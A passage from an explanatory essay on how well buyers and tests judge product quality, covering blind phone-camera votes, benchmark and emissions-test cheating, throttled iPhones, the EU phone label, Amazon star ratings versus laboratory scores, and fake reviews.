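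In 2023 Brownlee compared 20 phones in three scenes: ordinary daylight, low light and a portrait. About 20 million votes produced an Elo rating for each phone, a system best known from chess. When a photograph wins a vote, its phone gains points and the other phone loses them, and an unexpected win moves more points than an expected one. If phone A has *d* more points than phone B, the standard formula predicts that A's photograph will win with probability

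P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time. The top three, according to 9to5Google's *Pixel 7a, 8 Pro, and Fold sweep blind camera test*, were all made by Google, and the cheapest came first. The Pixel 7a cost about $460 at the time, while the Pixel 8 Pro had launched at $999 and the folding model at $1,799.

Brownlee attributed earlier results to people's tendency to choose the brighter picture. Voters notice exposure and colour at once, but they may miss fine detail on a small screen, especially after a social network has compressed the image. A manufacturer could therefore win votes by brightening its photographs, even if this made them somewhat worse in ways that voters cannot see.

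The votes support Leike's claim that comparison takes little effort or skill. They also suggest that people shopping for a camera phone make little use of this ability, since voters did not reliably prefer photographs from more expensive phones. But the 20 million votes cover only 60 photographs, taken by 20 phones in three scenes. The votes show very precisely which of those photographs Brownlee's audience liked, but much less about how each camera handles a running child, a distant bird or a video. There is also no independent measure of whether the voters were right, and people can prefer a bright picture to an accurate one.

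### Software that detects a test

Speed is hard to judge in a shop because nearly every new phone feels fast. Reviewers therefore use benchmark apps, which run a fixed set of tasks and score the phone. The score is a proxy for everyday speed, and manufacturers have repeatedly found ways to raise the score without improving that speed.

In 2013 a member of a hardware forum noticed that the Samsung Galaxy S4 treated some benchmarks differently from other apps. The technology site AnandTech confirmed this in July, about three months after the phone went on sale. The phone's graphics chip could run at 533 MHz in certain benchmarks but only 480 MHz in games. That October the site Ars Technica ran a renamed copy of the benchmark Geekbench on Samsung's Galaxy Note 3, and the score fell because the phone no longer recognised the app. AnandTech found similar benchmark boosting on phones from several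 other manufacturers.

In 2022, Samsung's phones included a program called Game Optimizing Service, which was supposed to prevent overheating during games. Users discovered that it slowed more than 10,000 apps but not the major benchmarks. PhoneArena's *Geekbench delists four Galaxy S flagships because of Samsung's throttling behavior* notes that the slowed apps included Microsoft Office and Zoom. When testers renamed the benchmark apps, the phone slowed them too.

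Geekbench removed every model of the Galaxy S10, S20, S21 and S22 from its Android rankings, according to Android Authority's *Geekbench bans multiple Samsung flagships for 'benchmark manipulation'* (2022). Geekbench objected, in remarks quoted in TechSpot's *Geekbench bans four generations of Galaxy devices over benchmark manipulation*, that Samsung's software chose which apps to slow by their names rather than by what they were doing. It did not object to slowing down to control heat, which phones often do. Samsung promised an update that would let users prioritise performance. Geekbench had earlier removed the OnePlus 9 and 9 Pro for similar behaviour, according to BGR.

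The software had been active since the S10, which went on sale in 2019, so it took up to three years for anyone to expose the practice. Renaming an app takes minutes, but the hard part was suspecting that the name mattered. Professional reviewers missed it too. CyberShack, which used Geekbench and similar apps in its own reviews, admitted in *Samsung flagships are throttled* that it was less savvy than the companies that make those apps. Buyers relied on reviewers, who relied on scores from benchmark apps that Samsung's software did not slow down.

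Volkswagen deceived official testers in much the same way. Software in its diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. The laboratory's instruments were accurate, but the test was predictable enough for software to recognise. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured emissions with portable equipment while driving on ordinary roads, and reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. US regulators publicly accused the company in September 2015, about seven years after the first of these cars went on sale there. Drivers had no way to notice the excess emissions, and most of the harm fell on other people.

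### The slowed iPhones

Apple's customers noticed that something was wrong but did not know why. In late 2016 some iPhone 6s phones began shutting down with 30% of their charge left. A processor at full speed can briefly need more power than a worn battery can supply. In January 2017 Apple released a software update, iOS 10.2.1, that limited the processor on phones with worn batteries. Apple announced that the update would reduce the shutdowns but did not disclose how.

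In *iPhone Performances and their Batteries* (Poole, 2018), John Poole, founder of Geekbench maker Primate Labs, told a Canadian parliamentary committee how an explanation for slow iPhones emerged. Geekbench users complained to Primate Labs about slow iPhones in September 2017, but the company found no obvious cause and could not reproduce the problem. In December, a Reddit user reported that a new battery had brought a slow phone back to full speed.

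Poole could check because Geekbench users upload their scores to a shared database. He plotted about 120,000 results from the iPhone 6s and iPhone 7, separating them by software version. Before the update, nearly all the 6s scores sat around a single peak. After it, a large peak remained at the normal speed, but four smaller ones had appeared at lower speeds. Batteries wear out gradually, so wear alone would not suddenly sort phones into a few distinct speeds. On December 18, MacRumors' *Geekbench Results Visualize Possible Link Between iPhone Slowdowns and Degraded Batteries* (2017) quoted Poole as saying the change was "too abrupt to be just a function of battery condition". Two days later, Apple confirmed that it was limiting the phones, in a statement quoted in Gray's *Yes, Apple Is Slowing Down Your Old iPhone. Here’s Why* (2017).

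The pattern went unnoticed for about eleven months, although many thousands of people had the evidence. A single owner with a low score could blame heat, a faulty app or the phone's age. The pattern became visible only when someone combined many owners' scores. In the meantime, an owner who concluded that the phone was worn out might have bought a new one, when a $79 battery replacement would have fixed the old one.

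Apple apologised, cut the price of a replacement battery to $29 and promised to give owners more information about their batteries, as Fortune (2018) reported. In 2020 it agreed to pay $113 million to settle claims by 34 US states that it had misled customers. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Becerra Announces $113 Million Multistate Settlement Against Apple* (2020), Apple must now tell affected owners when an update materially changes their phone's speed, and must show the state of the battery in the phone's settings. If Apple reports this information honestly, owners can now check in seconds what it once took a database to reveal.

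### The Galaxy Note 7

Some faults are so rare that most owners would not discover them even after long use. Samsung began selling the Galaxy Note 7 on August 19, 2016, and most reviewers praised it. Within days, owners reported that phones had caught fire. On September 2, after 35 reported cases worldwide, Samsung stopped sales and offered to replace about 2.5 million phones.

That was roughly one reported case for every 70,000 phones. A laboratory that used 100 of them over the same two weeks would have had about a one in 700 chance of seeing a failure. Nearly every owner could truthfully have called the phone excellent. Owners as a group found the danger quickly because there were so many of them and because a fire is easy to recognise without instruments.

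Finding the cause was much harder. Samsung had bought batteries from two suppliers. It first blamed one supplier's batteries and sent out replacement phones with the other's. Some of the replacements also caught fire, and in October Samsung discontinued the model. In January 2017 it reported that it had tested about 200,000 phones and 30,000 separate batteries, and had found a different defect in each supplier's batteries. Samsung had therefore misjudged its own phone twice, before the launch and again when it approved the replacements.

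### The European phone label

Since June 20, 2025, phones sold in the European Union have had to carry a label covering several of these hidden qualities. The rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1669* (2023), which set out the following measures when the Commission adopted it:

| Item on the label | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Battery endurance | Hours a full charge lasts while the phone repeats a fixed series of tasks |
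| Energy efficiency, A to G | Those hours divided by the battery's capacity in watt-hours |
| Battery lifespan | Charging cycles before the battery falls to 80% of its rated capacity |
| Drop resistance, A to D | Falls from one metre that at least four of five phones survive |
| Repairability, A to E | Ease of dismantling, fasteners, tools, spare parts, software updates and repair information |
| Dust and water protection | A standard two-digit code |

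For the battery test, an app makes the phone repeat a 150-minute cycle until it switches off. The phone is idle for 120 minutes of each cycle and spends the rest on calls, web browsing, video, gaming and file transfers. The *Product Information Sheet* for one Apple phone in EPREL, the EU's public product registry, gives an endurance of 53 hours, less than 11 of them in active use. At a typical battery voltage of about 3.9 volts, the phone's battery capacity is about 18.8 watt-hours. Dividing 53 by 18.8 gives 2.8, just above the 2.7 needed for an A for efficiency. The hours are useful for comparing phones, but they are little help to someone who plays games all day, because each cycle includes only one minute of gaming. A phone with an A for efficiency may still run out quickly, because its battery may be small.

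In the drop test, a rotating barrel repeatedly drops the phone onto steel backed by hardwood. Testers check five phones of the same model after 45, 90, 180 and 270 falls, and testing continues as long as at least four still work. To earn an A, at least four must still work after 270 falls. A phone with a cracked screen still passes if it is safe and fully functional, which would surprise many owners.

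Five phones are also very few. Suppose that each phone of a certain model has a probability *p* of surviving 270 falls. The chance that at least four out of five survive is

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p)

If *p* is 80%, this comes to about 74%, so the same model would miss its A by chance in roughly one test out of four.

Apple's *EU Energy Label for iPhone and iPad* (2025) suggests that the actual results vary even more. Apple asked three outside laboratories to repeat the drop test on iPhones, telling them only to follow the regulation. In one case their results differed by three letter grades, the full range from A to D. One reason is that the rules leave many details unspecified, such as the type of hardwood, so both soft balsa and very dense ipe would qualify. Apple also reports that the most common failure in its own barrel tests did not match the damage it sees in customers' phones, partly because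 the barrel drops phones on their corners too often.

The sampling problem is real even though Apple, which points it out, has an interest in discrediting a test that gave its phones lower grades than it wanted. Apple's account of the battery test also shows how much freedom manufacturers have. The regulation does not mention one setting on the equipment that simulates a mobile network. Turning it on makes the phone keep transmitting unnecessary data and lowers the efficiency result by about one grade. Apple left it off, arguing that no real network works that way, while some other laboratories turned it on. With it off, all iPhones qualified for an A, but Apple declared a B in case an outside tester disagreed. A shopper who saw a B on an iPhone and an A on a rival phone could not tell whether the rival was more efficient or its manufacturer was less cautious.

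Manufacturers carry out the tests themselves, a weakness that Notebookcheck also criticises. The European Commission's *Smartphones and Tablets* explains that the design rules for phones do forbid Volkswagen's trick of building devices to alter their performance under test. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2025/2006* (2025) removed the separate ban for phones because a broader law on product design now covers them. But a ban works only if somebody looks for violations, and checks on even the simplest entries have been poor so far.

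Thomas Opsomer, who handles EU policy for the repair company iFixit, described a check of 2,334 phone entries in the registry in 2026. Manufacturers must link to their repair instructions and spare-part prices, but only about 18% of the entries led readily to either. Almost exactly half were blank, and nearly 5% referred people to the shopping sites Temu or AliExpress. Some manufacturers gave themselves full marks for providing information that was missing. iFixit sells parts and tools, so it benefits from stricter rules, but anyone can check the registry for blank fields.

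Checking a phone's repairability score is easier than measuring its battery. Opsomer argues that outsiders could verify most of the score if manufacturers had to publish the full calculation, but they don't have to. The score also leaves out the price of parts. To find the price of a new screen, a shopper has to follow the registry link and search the manufacturer's website, which takes several more clicks even for Apple and Samsung.

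It is less clear how much buyers use the label. Online shops may show only a small arrow with the efficiency grade, and show the durability and repair grades only after a click. Many shops do not show the label at all. Opsomer found it missing from 690 of 1,671 phones on the German website of the retailer MediaMarkt, and from 19 of the 113 on display in its Brussels shop. He found no labels in smaller shops.

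## Amazon star ratings compared with laboratory tests

Online shops that leave out an official label almost always show a star rating. TED's *Use online reviews to decide what to buy?* (2019) describes how Bart de Langhe, a marketing professor, chose a car seat for his newborn son. A salesperson recommended a $300 seat from a well-known brand, and the shop also had a $50 seat from a brand he did not know. He read other buyers' reviews on his phone, found mostly praise for the $300 seat and bought it. He later learned that Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products in its own laboratories, had scored the $300 seat significantly lower than the $50 one for both crash protection and ease of use.

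Few parents ever learn how well a car seat protects a child in a crash, so reviewers could hardly have warned a buyer about that. Ease of use is an experience attribute, which reviewers could judge from regularly using their own seat. But most had probably used only one seat recently, so they didn't know whether another was easier to use.

### Slightly better than a coin toss

De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016), in *Navigating by the stars*, made the same comparison on a much larger scale. They compared Amazon ratings with Consumer Reports scores for 1,272 products in 120 categories, including bike helmets, sunscreen, air filters and blood pressure monitors. They chose categories that economists call vertically differentiated, where buyers broadly agree on what makes one product better than another. Buyers of smoke alarms, for example, want one that reliably detects smoke. The products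 had 344,157 ratings in total, according to The Fiscal Times' *Here's Why You Shouldn't Trust Those Product Reviews on Amazon*, an average of about 270 each.

The higher-rated of two products also had the higher test score 57% of the time, de Langhe said in University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers' trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study*. The figure would be 50% if star ratings were unrelated to the test scores and 100% if they matched perfectly.

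The researchers also compared Amazon ratings with resale prices, which gave them a check that did not depend on Consumer Reports. De Langhe expected higher-rated products to have higher resale prices, because products that work well and last should keep more of their value. The ratings did not show this pattern, and according to The Fiscal Times, Consumer Reports scores predicted resale prices better. This is only supporting evidence, because people who buy second-hand goods also have to guess at quality.

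Price also predicted the test scores better than the star ratings did. A shopper choosing between two products would have picked the one that scored higher in the laboratory more often by buying the more expensive one than by buying the one with the higher star rating.

### What 57% is worth

The figure is easier to interpret as a correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. Suppose that ratings and quality are jointly normal within each category. This means that each follows a bell curve and that quality rises in a straight line with rating, apart from random scatter. If a shopper takes two products at random, the probability that the one with the higher rating also has the higher quality is

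P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where *r* is the correlation between rating and quality. Setting P to 0.57 gives *r* = sin(0.07π), or about 0.22. The square of this is about 0.05, so differences in rating account for roughly 5% of the variation in quality.

Most shoppers choose from more than two products. Under the same assumptions, a product whose rating is one standard deviation above average has an expected quality *r* standard deviations above average. The highest of ten values from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Someone who always buys the top-rated of ten products therefore gains

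0.22 × 1.54 ≈ 0.34

standard deviations of quality over someone who picks at random. A perfect judge would gain the full 1.54.

If ten blenders come from a category where test scores average 60 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10, a random pick scores 60 on average, the top-rated blender 63.4 and the best blender 75.4. Choosing by stars achieves 22% of the possible improvement over a random pick, however many blenders there are. With 50 blenders, the top-rated one scores about 64.9 on average and the best one 82.5.

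Real ratings fit these assumptions only loosely. Amazon averages tend to bunch near the top of the scale instead of following a bell curve. The calculation also applies one correlation to all 120 categories, although stars might be a decent guide to headphones and useless for smoke alarms. It measures only the average gain, but ratings that are poor at ranking decent products could still help people avoid one that breaks within a week.

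A low correlation can also arise because the products are nearly the same. Suppose that each product's rating equals its quality plus an error that has nothing to do with quality. The correlation then depends on how large the errors are compared with the differences in quality:

r = 1 / √(1 + (error spread / quality spread)²)

A correlation of 0.22 means that buyers' errors vary about 4.5 times as much as the products' quality. If quality varied twice as much and the errors stayed the same size, the correlation would rise to 0.41 and the agreement to 63%. Competition may well narrow the differences in quality, since shops tend to stop selling plainly inferior products. A buyer who chose the worse of two products would then get one that was only slightly worse.

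But close competition cannot be the whole explanation. Price predicted the same products' scores better than stars did, so the differences were large enough for another simple signal to reflect. De Langhe's two car seats also differed significantly in crash protection, where a small error may matter a lot.

### How far shoppers trust the stars

De Langhe and colleagues found that a product's average rating is often based on too few ratings to be informative. Suppose that individual ratings of a product have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars. The average of 25 ratings then has a typical chance error of 1.2/√25, or 0.24 stars. The difference between two such averages has a typical error of about 0.34 stars, so chance alone could easily produce the gap between a product with 4.6 stars and one with 4.2. With 400 ratings each, the typical error in the difference falls below 0.1 stars, and chance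 alone would be unlikely to produce the same gap.

Ratings agreed more closely with Consumer Reports when more people had rated the product. But extra ratings remove only the errors that differ from one buyer to the next. None of the reviews Wentworth found of his air conditioner mentioned that it drew hot air into the house, and another thousand owners would probably have missed it too.

The people who leave ratings are also an unusual group. The Conversation's *How to split the good from the bad in online reviews* cites an American survey in which 78.5% of consumers had looked online for information about a product or service, but only 34% had posted a review. De Langhe argues that buyers with extreme opinions are the most likely to post, and some reviews are fake.

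In experiments, de Langhe and colleagues gave people several clues to a product's quality, including price, average rating and number of ratings. Participants relied heavily on the average. They did not lower their trust in it enough when few buyers had rated the product, and they gave less weight to price, although price was the better predictor of test scores. More than 70% of participants said they used ratings and reviews to judge durability, reliability, safety and performance, which are the qualities that laboratories test. The researchers called this trust in ratings an "illusion of validity", a psychologists' term for confidence that the evidence does not justify.

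De Langhe's shoppers misjudge the evidence about a product, whereas Wentworth's buyers overlook a flaw in the product itself. The shoppers would make this mistake even if every reviewer had reported honestly and carefully.

### Whether the tests measure what buyers want

The *Journal of Consumer Research* published three commentaries on the study, and de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein replied to all of them in *Star wars* (2016). Itamar Simonson questioned whether objective performance matters. Ratings might be valuable because they convey what a product is like to own, which a laboratory does not measure. A buyer may sensibly prefer headphones that look good and feel light to a pair with a flatter frequency response. The argument is much weaker for smoke alarms and car seats, because owners can be happy for years with a product that would fail in an emergency.

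Russell Winer and Peter Fader thought the results were neither insightful nor important. De Langhe and colleagues replied that the two had misunderstood the study's purpose. This reply is partly convincing, because their main claim was about the gap between how informative ratings are and how much people trust them. A low correlation may not surprise a marketing researcher, but the shoppers in the experiments evidently did not expect one. De Langhe and colleagues agreed with Robert Kozinets that the study covered only a narrow part of consumer experience.

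Consumer Reports (2021) states that its ratings combine laboratory tests with feedback from owners about how products hold up and how satisfied they are. In a typical year, it invites about three million members to take surveys covering up to 40 product categories, and uses the answers to predict each brand's reliability and owner satisfaction. If owners' opinions also influenced the scores in the 2016 study, some of the 57% agreement came from one group of owners agreeing with another, and stars are an even weaker guide to laboratory results than that figure suggests.

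An overall score also depends on how the testers weight its parts, so someone who makes soup every day and someone who makes one smoothie a week may both be right to disagree with a laboratory about which blender is best. Each would need to know how the blenders perform at their own task.

Written reviews can help people compare products on particular attributes. *Online Reviews*, by Meister and Reinholtz, tested whether people could tell which of two products was better on each of four attributes. The researchers chose pairs of blenders, gas grills and blood glucose meters that had similar overall scores from Consumer Reports but different scores on particular attributes. In three preregistered studies, with 159, 159 and 351 participants, they measured how closely people's comparisons matched the differences Consumer Reports had found.

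People who read the reviews were more accurate than those who saw only star ratings and those who saw the manufacturer's specifications. The advantage over specifications is more impressive, because a specification sheet describes individual attributes, while a single overall rating cannot show which grill heats more evenly. In the third study, participants also had to recommend a grill to someone with stated preferences, and reading reviews helped them choose the more suitable one. So ordinary owners notice useful things about their purchases, and much of this information is lost when a website reduces it to an average.

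### Rating one product at a time

Leike's example involved comparing phones, and the voters in Brownlee's camera tests saw two photographs together. An Amazon reviewer usually rates one product by itself, and the shopper then compares products using ratings from different people. Meister and Reinholtz argued in *User-Generated Star Ratings Are Not Inherently Comparable* (2022) that comparing these ratings can put products in the wrong order even when every rating is sincere.

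They cite an experiment in which the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked some people to rate the size of the number 9 on a ten-point scale and others to rate 221. The average rating was 5.13 for 9 and 3.10 for 221. People presumably compared 9 with other single-digit numbers, and 221 with numbers up to 999.

To test whether the same thing happens with something people get through effort, Meister and Reinholtz created two paid online tasks. In both, people counted the zeros in ten grids of ones and zeros and earned a bonus for each correct answer. The bonus was 5 cents with 90% probability in either task. The other 10% of the time, the better task paid 25 cents and the worse one paid 4 cents. The better task therefore never paid less, and it paid 43% more on average (7 cents per correct answer instead of 4.9).

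Each of 201 workers did one randomly chosen task and rated it. The worse task got the higher average rating, 4.44 stars compared with 3.73 for the better one. Most people in both groups earned 5 cents per answer, but those doing the better task had just missed earning 25 cents, while those doing the worse one had just avoided earning only 4.

The researchers then let 497 new workers choose between the tasks, and gave them different information:

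| Information shown | Share who chose the worse task |
|---|---|
| Pay | 4.3% |
| Star ratings | 92.3% |
| Pay and star ratings | 15.1% |

The workers in the last group had all the facts they needed, but the ratings led about one in nine of them to choose the lower-paid task, judging by the difference from the group that saw only pay. Even after seeing what both tasks paid before choosing, workers still rated the worse task higher, giving it 4.78 stars compared with 3.91 for the better one.

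In a further study, Meister and Reinholtz showed written reviews alongside the ratings and found no evidence that the reviews helped with this problem. This need not contradict their result about blenders and grills. A review can describe how evenly a grill heats, but a reviewer disappointed with a bonus may have little to write about beyond that disappointment.

The tasks exaggerate what happens in shops, because the researchers designed them to produce strong disappointment and removed every other difference. The experiment shows that sincere ratings can reverse the true order of quality, but not how often this happens on Amazon. It gives another reason why buyers' satisfaction is a poor substitute for measured quality, because a seller who promises a lot may get lower ratings than one who promises little and delivers slightly less.

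### Price pushes ratings both ways

Expectations also depend on price. Reinholtz gave CU Boulder Today the example of someone who buys $500 headphones on Amazon and leaves a one-star rating over any problem at all. In six studies published in November 2025, Ying Zeng and colleagues tested this idea with products such as power banks, home projectors and maps. One group rated products they had used, and a separate group of prospective buyers interpreted the ratings. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *You're probably misreading online reviews. Here's why* (2025), raters were harsher on more expensive products. The prospective buyers did not allow for this, so they underestimated the quality of expensive products and sometimes thought cheaper ones were better.

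De Langhe and colleagues had found the opposite. Among products with the same Consumer Reports score, more expensive ones and those from premium brands had higher Amazon ratings. De Langhe took this as a sign that price and advertising influence how buyers experience a product, though expensive products may also be better in ways the tests don't measure, such as looks or feel.

Both results may be right. On Amazon, expensive products usually have respected brands and more careful design, which could raise ratings more than high expectations lower them.

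The studies also disagree about what consumers think ratings measure. Zeng says that people take a rating as a measure of quality alone. In an earlier version of the 2016 study, also called *Navigating by the Stars*, consumers believed that ratings reflected value, meaning quality minus price. Whichever is right, four stars on a $30 projector does not mean the same thing as four stars on a $300 one, and the rating does not show readers how to adjust for the difference. Zeng admits that she still falls for cheap products with high ratings.

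### How much ratings help people who buy books

The most favourable evidence for star ratings comes from books, where there are no laboratory tests and the reader's enjoyment is much of what matters. *Digitization and Pre-purchase Information* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2021) used daily sales ranks for 10,641 titles during 2018 to compare the effects of Amazon ratings and professional reviews on American book buyers.

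A good book gets both high ratings and high sales, so a correlation between them does not prove that ratings cause sales. Reimers and Waldfogel therefore followed the same editions on Amazon's American, Canadian and British sites, which had separate ratings. If a book's rating rose in one country but not another, and its sales improved only where the rating had risen, the higher rating probably caused the increase.

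They estimated that a 1% increase in a book's star rating raises its sales by about 0.6% on average. The effect was about 0.4% for books with relatively few ratings and 0.8% for those with many, and it was close to zero for books with the fewest. Book buyers therefore seem to give some weight to the number of ratings. The people in de Langhe's experiments gave it too little, and the sales figures do not show whether book buyers do the same.

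To estimate the value of the ratings, the researchers worked out what people would have bought without them, if they had guessed each book's quality from its publisher, its genre and the author's experience. They measured the benefit as consumer surplus, which is what a purchase is worth to buyers beyond the price they pay. Ratings added $35.83 million in 2018, and reviews in six major newspapers added $3.18 million. Almost all of the gain came from people buying better books instead of worse ones.

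For a book that had both, a newspaper review was worth about twice as much as a star rating. Star ratings were worth more overall because nearly every book on Amazon gets one, while newspapers review only a few percent of new books. Under the less pessimistic assumption that, without Amazon, every buyer could consult 20 friends who had read the book, ratings would still add three times as much as professional reviews.

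The total is modest, though. Amazon sold roughly 309 million physical books in the United States that year, based on the sales figures that Reimers and Waldfogel use, so the ratings were worth about 12 cents per book. The calculation also assumes that a book's star rating is its true quality, so it estimates how much ratings help if they are accurate. It does not test whether they are accurate, which is de Langhe's question.

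Even for books, an average combines the opinions of people who want different things. Among books that the newspapers had not reviewed, Amazon users who had also rated a professionally reviewed book gave an average of 4.30 stars, while other users gave 4.50. The combined average would be slightly too high for a reader with the first group's tastes.

### Strawberry jam and expert tasters

People judge better when they can compare products directly. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 college students to taste strawberry jams, and compared their preferences with the ratings of seven trained tasters, who had scored 45 jams on 16 characteristics, such as sweetness and aroma, for Consumer Reports. The researchers bought the jams that had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th, according to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*.

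The students tasted a teaspoon of each of the five jams and rated them on a nine-point scale. Before rating them, some wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. For the students who had not analysed the jams, the average correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.55, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. For the students who gave reasons, it was only 0.11. By the formula used above for Amazon ratings, these correlations correspond to agreeing with the experts about roughly 69% and 54% of pairs of jams, respectively.

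The higher figure is good evidence for Leike's claim that comparison takes little skill. Students with no training, who could not have made any of the jams, gave ratings fairly close to those of professional tasters after five teaspoons. But they had an easier task than Amazon's reviewers. They tasted all the jams in one sitting without seeing the brand or price, and the jams ranged from almost the best to almost the worst. They were also judging flavour, which is apparent at once, unlike whether a jam will keep for a month.

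The drop among students who gave reasons is harder to interpret. Wilson and Schooler thought that people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words, which may have little to do with why they liked the jam. However, most students tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions to any of them, and may have mixed them up. According to The MIT Press Reader, five students in an early version explained each jam immediately after tasting it and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to establish whether mix-ups caused the drop.

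Another objection, much like Simonson's, is that it is hard to call a student wrong for preferring the jam that experts ranked 32nd. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues accepted this in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), where they wrote that their earlier standard for a good decision was "open to question" and replaced expert opinion with people's own later satisfaction.

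Researchers showed 43 female students five posters. Two were reproductions of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous pictures, two of which showed cats. About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. All the students then chose one to take home. Of those who had not written reasons, 20 of 21 chose a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had.

About three and a half weeks later, the researchers telephoned the students and asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, whether they planned to keep it, how much they liked it and how much money they would want for it. Students who had given reasons were less satisfied on average than the others, although both groups had liked their posters about equally when they chose them. The least satisfied were those who had given reasons and then chosen a humorous poster, but the researchers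 reached only six of them.

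## Fake reviews, shopping agents and sellers who influence the judge

Most of the errors in star ratings described so far were honest, and some of them cancel out as more people leave ratings. A seller who pays for five-star reviews adds a deliberate error that always favours the seller's own product, so it does not average out, and the seller can increase it by buying more reviews.

### A refund for five stars

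He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, studied the private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit fake reviewers. On an average day in 2020 they found about 23 of these groups, with roughly 16,000 members each. A recruit buys the product on Amazon and posts a five-star review, and the seller refunds the purchase. Sellers offered an extra payment, which averaged $6.24, for about 15% of the products. The reviews look genuine partly because the reviewer did buy the product.

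Research assistants picked posts from the groups more or less at random and found the matching products on Amazon, identifying about 1,500 between October 2019 and June 2020. The products averaged 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw their sellers recruiting reviewers, compared with 4.2 for competing products, although earlier campaigns may have inflated the 4.4. Almost none came from well-known brands.

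After recruiting began, the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20. The improvement in ratings faded within two to four weeks.

Many sellers also cut prices and advertised more at the same time, so the extra sales might have had other causes. Amazon's deletion of an unusually large number of reviews in mid-March 2020 helped to isolate the effect of the reviews. The 74 products in the sample that had started recruiting at about that time gained hardly any reviews. Allowing for where each group started, their sales ranks ended up about 45% worse than those of the products that had recruited at other times. The group of 74 is small, and its products were older on average, but He and colleagues matched the two groups on differences such as age and found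 no sign that they differed in price changes or advertising.

Once sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, sales fell and the share of one-star reviews rose. Two months after recruitment ended, more than 20% of new ratings were one-star among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when it began. Part of the rise occurred because paid five-star reviews no longer diluted the genuine ones. But average ratings also fell below their level around the start of the campaigns. The researchers conclude that buyers felt deceived. Some buyers may also have rated mediocre products more harshly because the inflated ratings had raised their expectations.

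### Why poor products have more to gain

Some economic models predict that fake reviews do little harm. In these models, good products gain the most from early promotion because satisfied customers return and recommend them. Their sellers therefore buy the most fake reviews, and the best products still get the highest ratings.

The costs point the other way. Let *λ* be the share of a product's price that remains after the cost of making it. For each fake review, the seller gives away one unit and pays sales tax, a payment fee and Amazon's commission, which together come to about 17.5% of the price in categories where the commission is 8%. Each genuine sale that follows earns *λ* minus that 8%. The number of extra sales needed to pay for one fake review is therefore:

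Q = (1.175 − λ) / (λ − 0.08)

He and colleagues compare two products that both sell for $25. The better one costs $20 to make, and its seller needs about eight extra sales to recover the cost of a review. The lower-quality one costs $15 to make, and its seller needs between two and three. The calculation leaves out punishment and repeat customers, both of which should favour the better product. But repeat customers matter less when people buy a product only once, from a brand they have never heard of, and the one-star reviews suggest that many of the sellers who bought fake reviews had poor products.

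### What ten thousand shoppers chose

Sales figures cannot show what the same shoppers would have bought if the reviews had been honest. Akesson, Hahn and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (2023). In February 2020 they asked 10,000 British adults to shop on an imitation of Amazon for headphones, a dashboard camera or a cordless vacuum cleaner. Each person saw five products at the same price and had a chance of winning the one they chose. The consumer group Which? funded the research and had already tested all the products, naming one in each category a Best Buy and another a Don't Buy.

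The researchers randomly assigned people to six versions of the shop. In five of them, the Don't Buy product had an inflated rating of 4.8 stars.

| Reviews of the Don't Buy product | Chose the Don't Buy | Chose the Best Buy |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 10.5% | 28.3% |
| Inflated stars | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| Inflated stars and fake text | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| Inflated stars and clumsy fake text | 21.5% | 24.0% |
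| Inflated stars, fake text and an endorsement from the shop | 24.7% | 24.6% |
| The same, with a warning about fake reviews | 18.9% | 23.9% |

People choosing at random would have picked each product 20% of the time. Shoppers were almost three times as likely to choose the best product as the worst when they saw genuine reviews, but equally likely to choose either when they saw inflated stars and fake text.

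The experiment probably exaggerates the drop. The researchers selected genuine reviews that agreed with Which?'s verdicts, so the first group had better information than Amazon usually provides. The researchers gave fake reviews only to the worst product, and its inflated rating also moved it up the search results, which may account for some of its extra popularity.

The clumsy fake reviews worked almost as well as the plausible ones, even though some described a face cream and others mentioned that the seller had offered money. Frequent Amazon users were more susceptible to the fake reviews than occasional users and spent less time on the task.

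The warning appeared as a banner with advice on spotting fakes. It cut the share of shoppers choosing the worst product by almost a quarter, and the researchers estimate that it recovered about 44% of the value shoppers had lost. But the people it helped moved to middling products, and the share choosing the best one did not rise. Knowing that a signal is unreliable helps shoppers ignore it, but isn't enough to identify a good product. Shoppers who saw the warning relied somewhat less on star ratings and somewhat more on brands.

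### Accuracy before and after sellers respond

Studies usually measure a signal's accuracy under whatever pressure sellers are putting on it at the time. The Amazon ratings that De Langhe studied, for example, may already have included some fakes. If more buyers start to rely on a signal, sellers have more reason to improve the signal instead of the product, as happened with phones that recognised benchmark apps. Sellers of poor products often have the strongest reason to do this, because an accurate signal would expose them. The signal can then become less accurate than the study found, even if buyers read it as carefully as before.

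Measuring how often ratings identify the better of two products can miss the damage from fake reviews, even if the measurement is taken after sellers respond. Suppose ratings rank ten products perfectly, and then the seller of the worst one buys enough reviews to reach first place. The ratings now get nine of the 45 possible pairs wrong. They still identify the better product in 80% of pairs, far above the 57% that de Langhe found on Amazon. But a shopper who always buys the top-rated product now gets the worst of the ten instead of the best. Sellers have a strong incentive to create errors at the top of the ranking, whereas accidental errors could fall anywhere in it.

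### Deletions, fines and lost customers

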